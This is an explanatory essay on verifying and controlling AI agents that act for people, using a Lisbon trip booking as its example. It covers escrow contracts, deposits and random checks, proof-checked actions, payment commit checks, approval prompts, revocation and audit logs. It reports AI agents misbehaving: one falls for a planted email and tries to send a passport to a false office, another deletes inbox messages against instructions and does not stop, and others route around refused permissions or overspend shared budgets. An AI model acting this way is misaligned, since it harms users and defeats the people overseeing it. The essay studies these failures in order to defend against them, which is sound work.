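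Errors accumulate as an account of a task passes from agent to agent. If each agent passes it on accurately 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the account is accurate about 77% of the time after five agents (0.95⁵). A signature from every agent would show who passed on the error, but wouldn't make the account more accurate.

A can avoid much of this by asking for the original evidence instead of B's summary. If C obtained a signed receipt from the hotel, B can forward it, and A can verify the signature and look up the reservation itself. A then no longer has to trust B or C about whether the reservation exists, though it still has to trust the hotel about the room. Tomašev and colleagues point out that B may not want to reveal its suppliers, but a hotel's receipt needn't name C, so B can often forward it without revealing that it used C.

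The claim that C compared fifty hotels is harder to support because no hotel would issue a receipt for a visit to its website. C could collect a website proof for each page, but this would require perhaps two gigabytes of uploads. A would probably do better to ask for the list of fifty prices and look up a few itself.

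## Escrow, deposits and contracts that pay on proof of completion

Checking a few of the hotel prices a helper agent returns takes little effort, but the buyer may already have paid for the work by then. Suppose Ana's agent platform orders a list of prices for 500 Lisbon hotels for €100, so that it can reuse them for other travellers. It has never dealt with the helper's operator. The helper may invent the list if the platform pays first, and the platform may keep the list without paying if the helper does the work first.

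Under escrow, a third party holds the €100 until the work meets an agreed condition. The two sides no longer have to trust each other, but both have to trust whoever decides whether the condition is met. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, a program called a smart contract can hold the money instead of a person who might keep it, but the program can't check whether the prices are right.

### One job from funding to release

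Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a draft standard that Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) proposed in February, defines escrow for jobs between agents. Each job has a client (here, Ana's platform), a provider (the helper) and an evaluator (perhaps a travel-data company).

1. The platform creates the job, describes the work, names the evaluator and sets a deadline. Either side can propose the price, and the platform can still cancel.
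2. The platform pays €100 worth of a digital token into the escrow contract. From now on it cannot cancel the job as the client.
3. The helper does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash of the list.
4. The evaluator decides. If it approves the work, the contract pays the helper, minus any fee. If it rejects the work, the contract refunds the platform. The evaluator can also reject the job before the helper submits anything.
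5. If the evaluator has not decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the platform.

The contract has no dispute step, so the helper cannot appeal if the evaluator wrongly rejects the list. The helper also goes unpaid if the evaluator is too slow. One developer in the discussion of *ERC-8183* wants wallets to refuse deadlines less than a day away, because these failures look like the provider's fault in its public record.

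The standard also lets the client act as evaluator, so the platform could take the list, reject it and get its €100 back. The client can also attach a "hook", an extra contract that runs before and after most steps. The hook can block those steps until the deadline, when the refund becomes available. A careful provider would check the evaluator and the hook before starting work.

Developers can add a dispute procedure by making the evaluator a separate contract. A developer in the discussion of *ERC-8004*, a related standard, describes one for calculations. After the provider submits a result, anyone can challenge it for a limited time. The provider and the challenger both put down deposits. They then compare their intermediate results, narrowing the disputed part to an eighth of its size in each round. A calculation of four billion steps takes 11 rounds, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. A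 proof of the one remaining step then settles who was wrong, and the winner takes both deposits and the escrow.

This would settle a dispute about whether the helper sorted the list correctly, but not one about what a hotel's website displayed last Tuesday, because a past event can't be re-run. For that, the evaluator needs outside evidence, such as a signed receipt, and a clear record of what the parties agreed. In *AESP* (Wang, 2026), the buyer's and seller's agents both sign the terms, so that neither can change them later and an escrow contract can verify both signatures. Wang has published the software and a plan for evaluating it, but no results yet.

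### The validation registry and actual use

An escrow contract can also base payment on a result recorded in a public registry. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed Ethereum standard, specifies separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks of their work. The helper's operator requests a check through the validation registry by naming a validator and supplying a link to the work. Only that validator can respond, with a score from 0 to 100. The evaluator in an *ERC-8183* job could read the score and release the money if it is, say, 80 or more.

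Since the provider's side chooses the validator, the platform should require a particular one before it funds the job. The validator may also respond more than once, so if the escrow pays on a first score of 90, a later score of 20 comes too late to stop the payment. The standard leaves validators' pay and penalties to others. A score also doesn't show which conditions the validator tested, so a developer discussing an early version of *ERC-8004* suggested a separate validator contract for each kind of condition.

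*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined use of the standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on the main networks. The other two registries had a lot of activity, but most of it did not involve working agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
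| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or damaging a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

An agent's owner is not allowed to review it from the same address, but can open another address to do so. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity.

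There is even less evidence of real use for the escrow standard, and it comes from developers' posts in the discussion of *ERC-8183*. One trial job had a budget of one dollar-backed token. Another participant called a beta version the first production deployment they knew of, and its developer advised users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until an outside audit. In a test of an AI evaluator, two of three models accepted the work and the third found the evidence insufficient. The evaluator rejected the job because the score of 0.667 was below its threshold, although the provider would have been paid under a simple majority vote.

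### When random checks make honest work pay

Checking all 500 hotels would cost Ana's platform about as much as doing the work itself. It could instead check some jobs at random and require a deposit that the helper loses if it gets caught. Let *w* be the payment, *c* the helper's cost of doing the work, *d* the deposit and *p* the probability of a check. Assume for now that a check always reaches the right verdict. The helper's average earnings are

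honest work: *w* − *c*

invented list: (1 − *p*)*w* − *pd* = *w* − *p*(*w* + *d*)

Honest work therefore pays at least as well as cheating if

*c* ≤ *p*(*w* + *d*)

If the job pays €100 and costs the helper €40, the platform has to check 40% of jobs without a deposit. A deposit of €100 reduces this to 20%, and a deposit of €300 to 10%.

Real checks sometimes reject good work. If this happens in a proportion *f* of checks on honest work, the honest helper earns *w* − *c* − *pf*(*w* + *d*) on average, and the condition becomes

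*c* ≤ *p*(1 − *f*)(*w* + *d*)

With *f* at 10% and a €100 deposit, the platform has to check about 22% of jobs instead of 20%. This is a small change for the platform, but the honest helper now loses money through no fault of its own. At the lowest checking rate that works, it loses an average of *fc*/(1 − *f*), or €4.44, per job, whatever the deposit. A larger deposit makes the losses rarer but larger. With a €100 deposit, the helper wrongly loses €200 (its payment and its deposit) about once in 45 jobs. With a €1,900 deposit, it loses €2,000 about once in 450 jobs. A large company can absorb a €2,000 loss, but a small operator might go out of business.

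Checks can also miss bad work. If they do so at rate *m*, the condition is

*c* ≤ *p*(1 − *m* − *f*)(*w* + *d*)

When *m* and *f* add up to 1 or more, the verdicts are no better than chance, and no deposit or checking rate will deter cheating. Some AI graders are close to that point. The best model in Advani's tests caught 13% of false successes while flagging 10% of conversations, so 1 − *m* − *f* was roughly 0.03. Even if such a grader checked every job, a €100 deposit would deter cheating only where honest work cost well under €10.

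The formula also assumes that the helper can't predict the checks. If the platform always looks up the first twenty hotels, the helper only has to get those right. The formula assumes too that cheating gains the helper nothing beyond the saved cost *c*. If a hotel pays the helper €100 to leave out cheaper rivals, inventing the list is worth €140, and the platform would need to check 70% of jobs even with the €100 deposit.

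Collusion between the provider and the evaluator does the most damage. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* described one person using two addresses to act as both. The job reaches its "completed" state, the escrow pays out and the records look normal, but the client gets nothing. An independent evaluator may also take a bribe. A helper about to lose a €200 deposit for inventing a list would pay up to €200 for a pass, so the evaluator needs more than that of its own at stake. If the platform judges the work, it shouldn't also receive the forfeited deposit, because it would then profit from rejecting a good list.

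### Proof before every action

Deposits work on average, but forfeiting €100 doesn't undo a breach such as an agent emailing a passport to a stranger. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi try to make such breaches impossible by requiring the agent to prove, before each action, that the action will comply with the contract.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's €300 fee goes into escrow. At every moment, the following must be true:

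spending ≤ €2,000, and

recipients of the passport ⊆ {the consulate}, and

every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10

The agent earns the fee when it has a confirmed booking for each night and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back. An AI model rates the hotels, using a prompt that both sides fixed when they signed.

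#### The Airlock

The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the fee and the passport and is the agent's only route to the outside world. Both sides use remote attestation to confirm that the host is running the agreed version. The Airlock offers a few tools, such as one for booking a hotel. Each tool has a model of everything that could happen while it runs, including fees, failures and changes that other people make.

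When the agent requests an action *i*, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let *K*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the constraints, and let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that the action, started in state *s*, could pass through state *s*′. For every state *s* that satisfies *K* and fits what the agent can see, the agent has to prove that

*D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′, and

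*K*(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ where *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds

Without the first line, an action that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because it would have no outcomes to check. The agent submits its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, the agent gets an error message and can try something else. The agent may have to search for a long time to find a proof, but checking one is quick.

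Prices and messages can change while the agent works on a proof, so the proof must also cover any changes during a set number of the Airlock's own steps. After those steps, the proof expires. Between the agent's actions, the Airlock tracks the deadline and closes the contract in time.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent, which tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again it gets the same recorded 5. Later it books a €900 room elsewhere. A fixed limit of €600 a night would also have protected the budget, but it would have blocked this booking even if the other two nights cost €500 each and the total was only €1,900. A planted email then persuades the agent to try to send the passport to a false visa office. The Airlock blocks this because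 the recipient isn't the consulate, a check that doesn't depend on recognising the email as an attack. The agent claims its €300 fee too early and gets nothing. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that it has met the goal and is paid without needing the family's approval.

#### What the proofs establish

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent tries. They also prove that the Airlock pays the fee only if the agent has met the goal when the payment begins, and that a contract with a deadline starts to settle or terminate by that deadline. The proofs have been checked in Lean and rest on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest or competent.

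| Assumption | What would break it in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug in the checker |
| The models cover everything the tools can do | A booking fee missing from the model |
| The Airlock's own steps keep to the constraints | A shutdown that starts too late to meet the deadline |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the hotel after the proof has passed |
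| The records stay true of the world | The payment company charges more than its limit |
| The written terms cover what the parties want protected | A missing condition |
| The agent has no other way to act | A saved password for the family's account |

For the budget, the argument is a chain of inequalities:

amount charged ≤ limits given to the payment company ≤ amounts recorded ≤ €2,000

The payment company has to guarantee the first step. The Airlock secures the second by recording each payment before sending it. If it waited for a receipt before recording a payment, the agent could order another while the earlier one was still being processed. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties write down who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails.

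The proofs do not show that an agent could arrange a trip this way, because an Airlock that refused every request would also satisfy the constraints. Ciliberto and colleagues have not run a practical trial. They propose measuring whether the contracts capture the task, whether agents find proofs in time and what the whole system costs. Most proofs in the travel example are simple arithmetic or short lists of cases, so current models should be able to produce them. Writing accurate models of hotels and payment companies looks harder. The paper covers only one agent under one contract. It leaves subcontracts and shared resources, such as the €1,000 shared by Ana's flight and hotel sub-agents, to a second paper.

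#### A contract with the wrong terms

Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". Their example is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates and destinations. An agent could satisfy every clause, prove it and collect its fee for a useless trip. The formulas in their own travel contract also leave out the city, so three well-rated rooms in three different cities would meet the hotel part of the goal.

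The hotel ratings can also be wrong, because a hotel can word its description to get a higher score from the model than it deserves. If the model records an undeserved 8, the agent can still use it in a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the model on misleading descriptions before the parties sign.

They suggest using AI "formalizers" to draft the terms themselves, explain them in ordinary language and search for results that satisfy the contract but that nobody would want. This is also untested, but it would be easier for the customer than reading formulas. If a formalizer showed Ana a flight landing in Lisbon on 12 June and a hotel booking starting on 19 June, she would see at once that the contract needed another condition.

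## Checking binding actions before they take effect

The Airlock makes an agent prove that every action is safe, even a fare search. Checking only binding actions would take less work, but someone would have to identify which actions are binding.

### Which actions deserve a check

An action deserves a check before it takes effect if at least one of these is true:

- It creates or gives up a legal right, as buying a ticket, accepting terms or cancelling a booking does.
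- Nobody can fully undo it at a small and predictable cost.
- It could cost more than a set amount, including charges that follow automatically.
- Together with earlier actions, it would break a limit that it wouldn't break alone.

For the second test, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and suggests a default policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | In the Lisbon trip |
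|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Comparing fares |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then tell the user | Editing a private itinerary |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Buying a seat with a €20 cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Giving a sub-agent access to Ana's airline account |
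| Irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Emailing her passport to a hotel |

It is often hard to tell which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were stricter. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests that included a later edit to a file, restoring a saved copy erased that edit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning recovery for each type of action in advance, and requiring more evidence and independent review where recovery is harder.

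Three hard cases show why all four tests are necessary.

Ana's agent writes a message accepting a €580 hotel room and sends it by mistake instead of saving it as a draft. Saving a draft can be undone, but sending the message is irreversible because the hotel may have read it even if the agent later deletes it. The message may also have formed a contract. The check should therefore happen before the agent sends a message, not before it writes one. A mail service can limit the harm from mistakes by holding each message for thirty seconds before it goes out.

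Ana's agent signs up for a travel service that is free for a month and then costs €15 a month. Today's payment is €0, so checking only that payment would miss the €165 Ana will owe by the end of the first year if nobody cancels. Checking the agent's later actions would miss the charge too, because the trial renews without the agent doing anything. The check at sign-up should therefore cover what Ana will owe if nobody does anything more. Blocking her card before the renewal would stop the payment, but she might still owe the money.

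A rule that checks only purchases over €50 would let through a thousand purchases of €1, although together they use up Ana's budget. Somebody has to keep a running total across all shops and sub-agents. European payment rules from 2018 deal with a similar problem. They let a bank skip its stronger identity check for online payments of up to €30, but only until the customer has made five such payments or spent €100 since the last check, depending on which limit the bank uses.

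Cumulative effects need not involve money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then tries to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so only software that tracks what went into the file can detect the problem. The paper's monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one of the agents tested.

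### Why the check belongs where the action takes effect

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret. If the mail server had required a separate confirmation before deleting anything, the agent's interpretation wouldn't have mattered.

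An agent may also find a way around a check. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software developers handle permission requests, refused several requests and watched the agent continue another way. A check on a booking tool won't stop the agent from buying the ticket in a browser. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, therefore argue that limits should cover effects, such as money spent or data disclosed, and not just access to particular tools. Permission to use a mail tool doesn't determine which messages the agent may send.

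The checker also has to get its facts from the action itself. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service that reads the price from the shop's signed checkout. If an agent submits a $200 checkout with a separate statement that the price is $1, the service rejects it. For Ana's flight, the wallet or bank is the best place for this check, because the payment has to go through it.

### The commit step

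The commit is the point at which a system makes an action final. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for checking payments at the commit, whether a person or an agent makes them. For Ana's €380 flight, it would work roughly as follows.

1. **Identify the actor.** The control system verifies that the request comes from the registered flight sub-agent, which has to prove that it holds its key.
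2. **Read the current limits.** It looks up what Ana allows now, since she may have changed her mind after issuing the token. A recent stored copy is enough for a small payment to a familiar seller, but a new payee or an irreversible payment requires a live lookup.
3. **Reserve the money.** It checks that €380 is available and sets it aside in one indivisible operation.
4. **Issue a single-use permission.** This lasts for seconds or minutes and contains a hash of the exact payment, including the payee, amount and currency.
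5. **Execute.** The software that connects to the payment network calculates the hash again from the instruction it is about to send. If the two match, it marks the permission as used and sends the payment.
6. **Record the outcome.** The system stores what happened and either counts the €380 as spent or releases it.

The agent can propose payments but never holds the bank or wallet credentials. It has a longer-lasting credential for making proposals, and the payment software must not accept that credential as permission to pay.

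The system must confirm ten conditions before a payment goes through, and it holds or refuses the payment if it can't confirm one of them. This is safe but can delay valid payments. If each check were independently unavailable 0.1% of the time, about 1% of valid payments would be delayed (1 − 0.999¹⁰).

Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which is developing the system, and report no tests of it. They acknowledge that it would not prevent a deceived person from approving a fraudulent invoice or stop an attacker who had taken over ChainIT's issuing systems. Existing payment networks generally don't recognise its permissions, so the software in front of them has to enforce the rules.

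#### Two payments at once

Step 3 matters most when several agents share a budget. In one of Blackburn and colleagues' examples, a company's purchasing agent has $5,000 left for the month when two requests for $4,000 each arrive at the same time.

| Moment | Separate checks | With a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request A finds $5,000 available and passes | Request A reserves $4,000, leaving $1,000 |
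| 2 | Request B finds $5,000 available and passes | Request B asks for $4,000 and fails |
| 3 | The system pays A | The system pays A |
| 4 | The system pays B, for a total of $8,000 | The total stays at $4,000 |

A database can check and reserve the money with a single command:

```
UPDATE budget
SET remaining = remaining - 4000
WHERE remaining >= 4000
```

The command succeeds for the first request. By the time the database handles the second, only $1,000 remains, so the condition is false and nothing changes.

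*Token Budgets* (2026), a study of agents that overspent their computing budgets, tested this problem with three sub-agents. Each tried to spend 23 units, 69 in total, from a shared budget of 60. They overspent in all 30 runs with separate checks, but never with a lock and a reservation.

The reason this works is simple. For a budget *B*, the system maintains

spent + reserved ≤ *B*

It accepts a new reservation only if the sum stays within *B*. Paying moves money from "reserved" to "spent", and cancelling a reservation lowers the sum, so neither can break the limit. Wei and Xiong prove that indivisible reservations protect shared limits in this way. But the final charge must also not exceed the amount reserved, which can fail because hotels and restaurants sometimes add fees or tips afterwards.

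Some card controls already in use are less strict. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the payment company's guide for businesses that issue cards, warns that its spending totals can be up to 30 seconds out of date. This rarely matters for a person with one card. But an agent making a €100 purchase every second could spend up to €3,000 over its limit before the total updated, unless another control stopped it. A business that wants a strict limit can keep its own counter and check it when Stripe asks whether to approve a payment.

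#### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

If the airline's system stops responding just after the wallet sends the €380, the payment may or may not have succeeded. Blackburn and colleagues require checking the outcome before retrying, because a blind retry could buy a second ticket. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) adds that the money must stay reserved until the outcome is known, however long that takes. If a timer released the €380 after ten minutes, the hotel sub-agent could spend money that the airline had already taken.

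The disadvantage is that Ana may be unable to use unspent money. *TrustBound* is even stricter. If an agent claims $300 of a $500 trip budget and its authority then ends, the whole $300 stays reserved, because the system cannot reclaim it automatically. A practical service would need a person or a bank reconciliation process to settle such cases.

### Whether the bank can recover the loss

The banking study by Kurz and colleagues combines the mandate check, budget check and booking in one step. It also examines whether the bank could cover the loss if a payment went wrong. A bank may have several sources of money for this, such as insurance and reserves, but each may cover only certain losses.

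In their main example, an existing payment could lose 4 units and a new one could lose 6. A general fund of 6 can cover either loss, while a restricted fund of 4 can cover only the existing one. The bank can accept the new payment by assigning the restricted fund to the old loss and the general fund to the new one. If the sizes of the funds were reversed, the total would still be 10, but only 4 units would be available for the new loss of 6. A check that only adds up the funds misses this shortfall, and it accepted 69 of 576 test configurations in which the bank could not have covered every loss.

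The researchers tested the commit step with 144 constructed histories. Most were variations on a 60-unit payment under a cap of 100, with 20 already used. Between the first assessment and the final decision, somebody might withdraw the mandate, evidence might expire, or the cap might fall. The correct answer was to release the payment in 21 histories and block it in 123. Two versions of the software that checked the current state got all 144 right.

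Another test covered 624 orderings of events involving two 40-unit payments. A system that checked the current state made the correct decisions every time. One that reused earlier information about the budget and recovery funds got 188 wrong, and one that reused the entire earlier decision got 362 wrong. Even with correct decisions, the bank exceeded its payment cap in 56 orderings because the cap fell after the bank had accepted a payment. A check at the commit can't prevent this, so the bank also has to monitor the commitments it has already made.

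These results show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would work well in a bank. The same team wrote the rules, the software and the expected answers. The tests used invented payments and did not measure how reliable a language model would be. Because a bank could avoid every bad payment by blocking everything, Kurz and colleagues also consider what happens to payments after they are blocked, which many designs ignore. They want each held payment to have a responsible employee, a deadline and a time for updating the customer. If the deadline passes, the case goes to someone more senior, but the payment stays on hold.

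### What stock markets and card companies learned

Stockbrokers handled fast automated orders long before AI agents existed. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct access to a market to check orders against preset financial limits before sending them. The broker has to control these checks itself and can't leave them to the customer whose program sends the orders.

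In 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades, but had not linked it to any automatic control that could stop them. An agent platform that only displays Ana's total spending would have the same weakness.

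Card companies also look for fraud by comparing each payment with past behaviour. This can catch fraud that a spending limit misses, such as a €580 payment to a fraudulent hotel when Ana has allowed €600. But it produces many false alarms, because fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a system detects 80% of fraud while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments, only about 7% of its alarms will be real. Agents may cause more false alarms at first, since buying from an unfamiliar shop at three in the morning is suspicious for a person but normal for an agent. Fraud monitoring therefore works better as an addition to fixed limits than as a replacement for them.

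### Asking a person

#### Tying consent to a permission

An agent can display "Buy this flight for €380?" and wait for Ana to click yes. Kasselman and colleagues say that such a click counts as authorization only if it is tied to a permission from the authorization server. They suggest using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard.

1. The agent's software asks the authorization server for Ana's approval.
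2. The server contacts Ana directly, for example through an app on her phone.
3. She proves her identity there and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the server issues a token to the agent's software.

The agent never sees Ana's login details and can't fake her approval. The token must also be specific. If Ana approves a €380 flight but the token allows any flight purchase, the agent could still spend €830. Blackburn and colleagues avoid this by tying each approval to the hash of the exact payment, so any change requires a new approval. Kasselman and colleagues note that CIBA may need further work for approvals in the middle of a task.

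#### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That could mean most requests are harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

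Anthropic published these figures to support making its automatic check the default, and the testers had no work of their own at risk. Yan's independent study is less favourable to automation. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Approving each action individually blocked about six percentage points more of the seven than automatic review did. However, the sessions were short, so people had less time to get into the habit of clicking yes.

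Yan also tested standing rules, which let people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when prompted. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133.

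Better prompts help, but they take more time. Hossain and colleagues used four kinds of prompt to show 80 people an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
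| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. The larger improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. Even with the best prompt, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests still got through.

#### When to ask

A person's attention is limited, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. Let *e* be the chance that the action is wrong, *h* the chance that the person notices, *L* the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and *k* the cost of interrupting her. Asking is worthwhile if

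*e* × *h* × *L* > *k*

Suppose 1% of flight purchases are wrong and Ana values the 33 seconds it takes to check one at €0.28. If she notices 17% of mistakes, asking her to check a €380 non-refundable ticket saves an average of €0.65, which is more than her time is worth. For a refundable ticket with a €20 fee, asking saves only €0.03, so it isn't worthwhile. If too many unnecessary prompts have reduced her chance of noticing a mistake to 5%, asking about the non-refundable ticket saves only €0.19 and is no longer worthwhile either.

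This favours asking for approval of a whole plan once, and then asking only about departures from it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully. NIST's *Back to the Future* also mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of prompts. Blackburn and colleagues would let an agent act alone within agreed limits but have it ask about a new payee, a changed account, a larger amount or an irreversible payment. Ana could approve the dates, fare conditions and budget in advance, and her agent would ask her again only before departing from one of them.

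*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may click yes out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. An agent that stopped asking Ana after twenty approvals might be mistaking her fatigue for a preference.

### Withdrawing authority in the middle of a task

Suppose Ana's meeting is cancelled and she withdraws her agent's authority while the agent is still making bookings. A service that checks only the agent's token will keep accepting it until it expires. If the token lasts *T* minutes and she withdraws authority at a random point in its life, the agent can continue for *T*/2 minutes on average and *T* at most, so a thirty-minute token leaves an average exposure of fifteen minutes. A shorter token reduces this exposure but must be renewed more often.

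The alternative is to tell every service that the authority has ended. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets an authorization server notify other services that it has ended a session or detected a risk. They require services that receive such a notice to stop using any stored permission. This can work within seconds, but only if the notice reaches every service that needs it.

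Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, show how it can fail. They divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. It puts a notice in the queue for delivery.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. That system stores it.
5. Every gateway, the software that admits or refuses an agent's requests, starts to enforce it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

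In their main test, two receivers each passed notices to four gateways, and the researchers cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the withdrawal appeared to have worked, but 112 of 225 later requests took effect. That proportion reflects how the researchers divided the requests and is not an estimate of how often this happens. The test does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. A better system would wait for confirmation from every gateway and check for later actions.

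Short expiry limits the damage when a notice gets lost. If a notice normally takes *d* seconds and fails with probability *q*, the average exposure is

(1 − *q*)*d* + *qT*/2

with *T* now in seconds. The table assumes a delay of two seconds and a failure rate of 1%.

| Method | Average exposure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty-minute token, no notice | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Eight-hour token with notices | About 2.4 minutes | 8 hours |
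| Thirty-minute token with notices | About 11 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Live check at every commit | Only payments already past the check | Only payments already past the check |

A live check is the safest option for payments, but it fails or blocks purchases when the service that stores Ana's current wishes is offline. The budget also limits how much money Ana can lose. If the agent has spent €380 of €1,000 and every payment goes through the shared counter, it can spend at most another €620, however long it takes to withdraw its authority.

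Ana's cancellation also has to reach the sub-agents. Kurz and colleagues point out that the token exchange standard leaves the way a cancellation spreads up to each system. The flight sub-agent's token may therefore keep working after Ana has cancelled the token it came from, unless the server links the two.

Withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't undo a purchase that has already gone through. If the airline issued the ticket a second before Ana withdrew it, somebody has to request the refund separately. Kurz and colleagues require a payment that reverses another to have its own authority, so an agent that has just lost its authority shouldn't be able to arrange the refund. Ana can request it herself, or give an agent a new permission that covers only cancelling the flight.

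## Audit records and the reconstruction of what an agent did

Suppose instead that Ana receives a non-refundable business-class ticket to Lisbon for €390. The price is below her €400 limit, so the payment passed the check on the amount. This time her agent didn't use a sub-agent. It requested a flight from the booking agency's agent, which in turn sent a request to the airline's agent. Ana complains, and each company blames another company's agent.

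Her bank's log has one relevant line:

```
2026-12-05 12:04:31   payment executed   EUR 390.00   agency-17
```

Any of three mistakes would have produced it.

| Agent at fault | What the agency received | What the airline received | What the airline sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | A request for any seat up to €400 | A request for any seat up to €400 | Business, non-refundable |
| The agency's agent | A request for refundable economy | A request for any seat up to €400 | Business, non-refundable |
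| The airline's agent | A request for refundable economy | A request for refundable economy | Business, non-refundable |

Ana might even have allowed the change herself, by approving a prompt she has since forgotten. The IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses a similar dispute to explain why existing logs aren't enough. They typically record a payment without connecting it to the customer's request, her approvals or the handovers between agents.

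### Four types of audit record

An audit record is a stored account of an instruction, delegation, permission change or action, kept for later checking. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types:

- Interaction records cover what passes between a person and an agent, including requests, replies, approvals and refusals. They can also cover conversations between agents.
- Delegation records cover handovers of authority. Each one names the giver and the receiver and sets out the scope and conditions.
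- Authorization transition records cover changes in what an agent may do, such as a first grant, an extra approval, a withdrawal or an expiry. In order, they let an auditor work out which permissions applied at any moment.
- Action records cover acts such as placing an order, at the point where the act took effect.

All the records of one job share a trace identifier. Each record also has a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to it. These identifiers travel with every request, either in a web header or inside the access token. Engineers already use a W3C standard called Trace Context to follow requests through many servers this way. Kühlewind and Birkholz would add who is acting, for whom and with what permission. Anyone who later obtains the records can put them together, so no central system has to monitor the whole job.

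Ana's app records what she asked for and approved, her agent's side records what it did and delegated, and the airline records the requests that reached it. The draft is not yet consistent about action records. Its overview assigns them to the agent and gives services a separate "service record", but its definition places them at the boundary where the act took effect. This matters to Ana because the airline's record of the order it received is good evidence against the agency, whereas the agency's own record of the order it sent is much weaker.

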